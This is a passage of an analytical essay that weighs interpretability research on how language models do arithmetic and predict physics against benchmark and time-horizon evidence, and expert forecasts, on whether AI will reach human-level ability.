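In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, solve problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much less likely the right answer became. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96 percent of performance on simple arithmetic. In each of the later layers, about 200 nodes, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough.

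Most of these nodes responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, certain remainders or certain digits. Several patterns together can determine an answer that no single pattern does. In an invented example, 226 − 68, a range of 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A final digit of 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a remainder of 2 on division by 3 leaves only 158. Real nodes raise or lower the scores of candidates rather than ruling them out. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb.

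They classified 91 percent of the important nodes as heuristics. When they switched off all the nodes for one type of heuristic, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. On problems the models got wrong, the relevant heuristics gave the right answer a weaker total push, even though there were slightly more of them on average.

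Of all the studies, this one comes closest to the skeptic's description of AI. Llama 3 does not seem to add and subtract by the method children learn, and its collection of rules fails on some simple problems. But the rules came from training, and researchers had to discover them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They chose the types of heuristic to look for, and all four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to use a method that works digit by digit.

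In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether such heuristics depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code, and found a core of nodes that the models used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the shared nodes' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

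The shared nodes show that the heuristics are not tied to one wording. The repairs are harder to interpret because the copied activity came from an attempt that had already reached the right answer, so copying it may have supplied that answer. The repairs show that the nodes can deliver an answer in either format, but not that the model could have worked it out in the format where it failed.

Anthropic's researchers found a more orderly process when they traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. According to Naganna and colleagues, they described arithmetic as running along two paths, one for the approximate size of a number and one for its precise value. This may be much the same mechanism as the bag of heuristics, described in less detail, since a rule about ranges gives the approximate size and a rule about final digits makes it precise. *Disentangling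 Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence as divided between heuristics and more structured mechanisms, with no unified account so far.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin". A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not need this middle step, which the researchers could manipulate as well as observe. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it identified possible rhyme words before it began a line, and these shaped the line. It also used some of the same internal circuits for different languages, to a greater extent than a smaller, less capable model did.

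These examples show that a network trained to produce the next token can learn to combine facts and prepare for later words, but not how often it does so. Anthropic chose the examples, studied its own product, and concedes that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

### Prediction without the law

A system can also predict very well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating ten million sequences of planets moving around suns according to Newton's laws, and training a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

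Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little further training so that it would predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples to do this, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, distances and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

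The test may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends partly on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the path gives very little information about the mass. However, three of the five formulas left out the distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions alone.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. About 90 percent of the networks' top choices were legal. When the researchers trained one network further to reproduce the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves. The shortcoming mattered in practice, because networks whose guesses depended more on the true board also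 did better at new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

This is better evidence for the skeptic than any argument about instructions, because it shows a specific way in which success at a task can mislead. It does not show that networks cannot learn laws. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 another group recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into its design. They also compare their own network to Kepler, who described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Kepler's not finding that explanation does not imply that brains are incapable of physics, and the same reasoning applies to networks.

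### Which rules, and how far they reach

If "rules" means any instructions that a computer carries out, a simulated brain would be made of rules too. In Shiu's model of a fly's brain, for example, each neuron follows a simple rule for when to fire, and a human brain simulated the same way would consist of billions of such rules. A skeptic who thinks that no set of instructions could produce intelligent behavior therefore needs a reason, like Penrose's, to think that even a perfect brain simulation would fail. Searle's argument about the man with the rule book is that intelligent behavior would not be enough for understanding, and it applies equally to every program.

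An objection specific to today's AI has to be about the kind of rules that training produces. Showing that these rules are heuristics is not enough, because people use heuristics too. The baseball player who keeps the ball's apparent motion steady follows a very simple heuristic that works for fly balls he has never seen before. Aytekin's network also learned a few simple rules, but they fail just outside the range of its training examples.

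More training can change the kind of solution a network learns. More work on Cyc added entries of the same kind, but in Nanda's network, more training on the same examples replaced memorized answers with a method that worked for nearly all the others. Vafa's network, however, learned from 20 billion tokens and could predict orbits almost perfectly without having learned the law of gravitation. Whether training produces a general method seems to depend on the task, the network's design and what the training rewards, so success with one ability is weak evidence about another. Researchers can test each ability with problems on which a general method and a collection of narrow rules would give different answers, such as the question about the forces on the planets.

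## Whether measured performance can replace the argument from the brain

Someone can expect human-level AI without believing anything about brains. AI systems already do many things that only people could do a few years ago, and they have improved quickly, so she may expect them to go on improving until they can do the rest. Her argument does not depend on whether the brain is a machine, whether it computes or whether anyone could copy it, so most of the objections to Sutskever and Chalmers do not apply to it. It assumes instead that test scores reflect real abilities and that progress will reach the abilities AI systems still lack.

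### The record

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the June 2026 revision of Tier 4 has 43 problems. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised set in September 2026 (rounded to 98 in the company's *GPT-6 Astra*). The two results come from different sets, but faulty problems cannot explain the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original problems had rejected every correct answer, a perfect system would have scored 58 percent.

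ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

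Astra's 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness, and many reports compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 percent. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that these are different tests and admits that it had made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score.

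The right figure for measuring progress since March is 62.7 percent. But 99.9 percent is at least as relevant to judging whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. METR's figures from 2026 include these:

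| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row shows only that the model had reached the end of the scale. A model with a long horizon isn't necessarily dependable, since by definition it fails half of the tasks at that length. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder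 to measure.

### High scores without the ability

Landgrebe and Smith reject measured performance as evidence. They argue that the test questions are often in the models' training data, that many tests are badly made, and that developers optimize their systems for the score.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real faults in published software. The best reported scores were near 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

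Memorized solutions make a model's score too high, while tests that reject working solutions make it too low. The 82 flawed problems, 59.4 percent of the 138 audited, make up about 16 percent of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. A system that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The audit is a good reason to ignore small differences between systems near that level, but it does not show that a system scoring 80 percent can't fix software.

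A later test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test was also meant to be harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from memorization. They have more direct evidence of memorization from multiple-choice tests in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a question. Some commercial models could guess the hidden answer, which would be hard to do without having seen the question before.

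Optimizing for a score can make it misleading even when nobody cheats. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will then score about 19 points too high on average. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, add that researchers chase top scores for the reputation and money they bring, although benchmarks are poor guides to performance in real use. They doubt that even the ARC tests are worth the publicity contest around them.

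Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a faulty test cannot establish whether an ability is present or absent. They say it would be a mistake to treat the failures of benchmarks as support for their claim that human-level AI is impossible. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

Memorization also cannot explain some results, because there was no answer to memorize. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. The proof may combine methods Sol learned in training, as most human proofs combine methods learned from others, but Sol cannot have copied the proof itself.

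### The prediction of failure on new material

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh, secret material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. They derive this prediction from their argument about non-ergodicity, and they think a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, already makes this limitation obvious. Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. The models solved the small puzzles and failed completely on the large ones.

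That evidence doesn't fit the prediction very well. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The puzzle is among the best-known exercises in computer science, so its rules and solution were surely in the models' training data. The models had trouble when the solution was long. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

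ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because ARC Prize built it to test how systems handle games they have not seen and does not publish the games it uses for the official scores. In March 2026 people could solve every game and the best model scored 0.5%, which seemed to support the skeptics. Six months later Astra solved most of the games under the same conditions.

ARC Prize had predicted that even if machines learned to win, they would remain less efficient than people, needing many more moves to work out how a game works. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average.

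Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the games are not new in the sense they care about. Developers can practice on the published games, which have the same format, and every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize agrees that the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. But if every kind of novelty that machines learn to handle stops counting as real novelty, no result could refute the prediction.

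Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the know-how people use without thinking about it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported the company's claim that the model controls robots much better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9 percent, against 29.8 for Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1. The same month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate.

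These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the relevant data can't exist, since models have evidently learned some physical skill from some kind of data. But only Anthropic knows what Fable's training contained, and a simulated robot that falls well short of a perfect score is far from matching a plumber's skill.

### From tests to work

Even an honest score on a sound test may be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much of people's paid work cannot be marked this way. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes METR's time horizons far too long as a guide to real work, and that the gap is growing.

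OpenAI has published figures that allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates of how often its agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, completed the company's real research tasks in 2026:

| Human time the task would take | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam is right about the level of performance. In October the agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although eight months earlier METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The rate of growth is harder to judge. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. If that pattern holds for longer tasks, agents in October would have completed 8-to-16-hour tasks about 24 percent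 of the time, slightly more often than they completed 2-to-4-hour tasks in March. That would be a fourfold increase in length in seven months, or a doubling every three and a half months. METR's January 2026 table gives a similar doubling time of about three months since 2024. Naam gets much slower growth from OpenAI's data because he measures the length of tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time, and because he starts in June.

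Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers give them.

Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. In two case studies, published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work by people. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. When they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases are a small sample, though. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so two picked at random would both be rejected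 more than half the time.

Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, supports the same conclusion. It found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when teams used the model for difficult biology, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For example, the model overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

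However, an average person couldn't do any of this research. By definition, human-level AI only has to match average people, but it has to do so across the whole range of human tasks. It therefore doesn't have to solve FrontierMath problems or write a publishable paper. The gaps that matter are in things most people can do, such as looking after a toddler, cooking in a stranger's kitchen or learning an office job over several months. The best-known tests barely cover these tasks, so AI's strongest results are on the tasks that matter least for meeting the definition.

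### How far a trend can carry

To predict when AI will close the remaining gaps, forecasters have to extrapolate some measure. Ordinary test scores work poorly for this because they stop at 100 percent. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast a later system's score on a test hard enough to challenge it, because nobody has written that test yet. METR's chart of task length became so popular with forecasters because task length has no upper limit.

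But a forecast also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. Test scores can usually rank two models, but they don't measure how much better one is. Lewis gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would transform science, while a slight increase in an already high success rate would matter much less.

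Minutes of human work look like a better scale, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress that followed GPT-4 somewhat less impressive, but it does not explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed the 30-minute mark.

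*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human completion times. METR treats them as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no tester completed. Allowing for this uncertainty changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

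A steady trend would not settle the matter either, because the pace may change. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

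Forecasters who know this record still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other events. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

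At the other extreme, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects that in 2027 there will be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but he considers an explosion far from inevitable, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ because they use different definitions, because the survey took place before Astra and METR's report, and because the forecasters disagree about whether the trend will continue.

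### What the brain adds to a trend

The brain shows that a machine can reach human-level performance, but not that the trend in AI performance will continue that far. For comparison, the men's world record for 100 meters fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009. A cheetah has run the distance in 5.95 seconds, so a body of muscle and bone can go that fast. If the record kept falling at the same average rate, men would match the cheetah's time in about 2350. Nobody expects this, because the cheetah's speed isn't evidence of how fast a human body can run.

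The brain likewise shows that a physical system can look after a toddler or learn an office job, but not that larger language models will learn to do so. Someone who doubts only that present methods will reach human-level AI learns much more from results such as Astra's and Fable's than from the brain. The brain's example is also needed less as systems master more tasks, since nobody needs it to be convinced that a machine can solve FrontierMath problems.

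The argument from the brain is still relevant to cost. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses about 0.067 cents of electricity per game. Astra's run through the whole set of games on the standard harness cost $26,098. The comparison is loose, because that price covers much more than electricity and people expect to be paid for their time. But the gap is large enough to suggest that far cheaper ways of learning such games are physically possible, including ways that no AI company has found.
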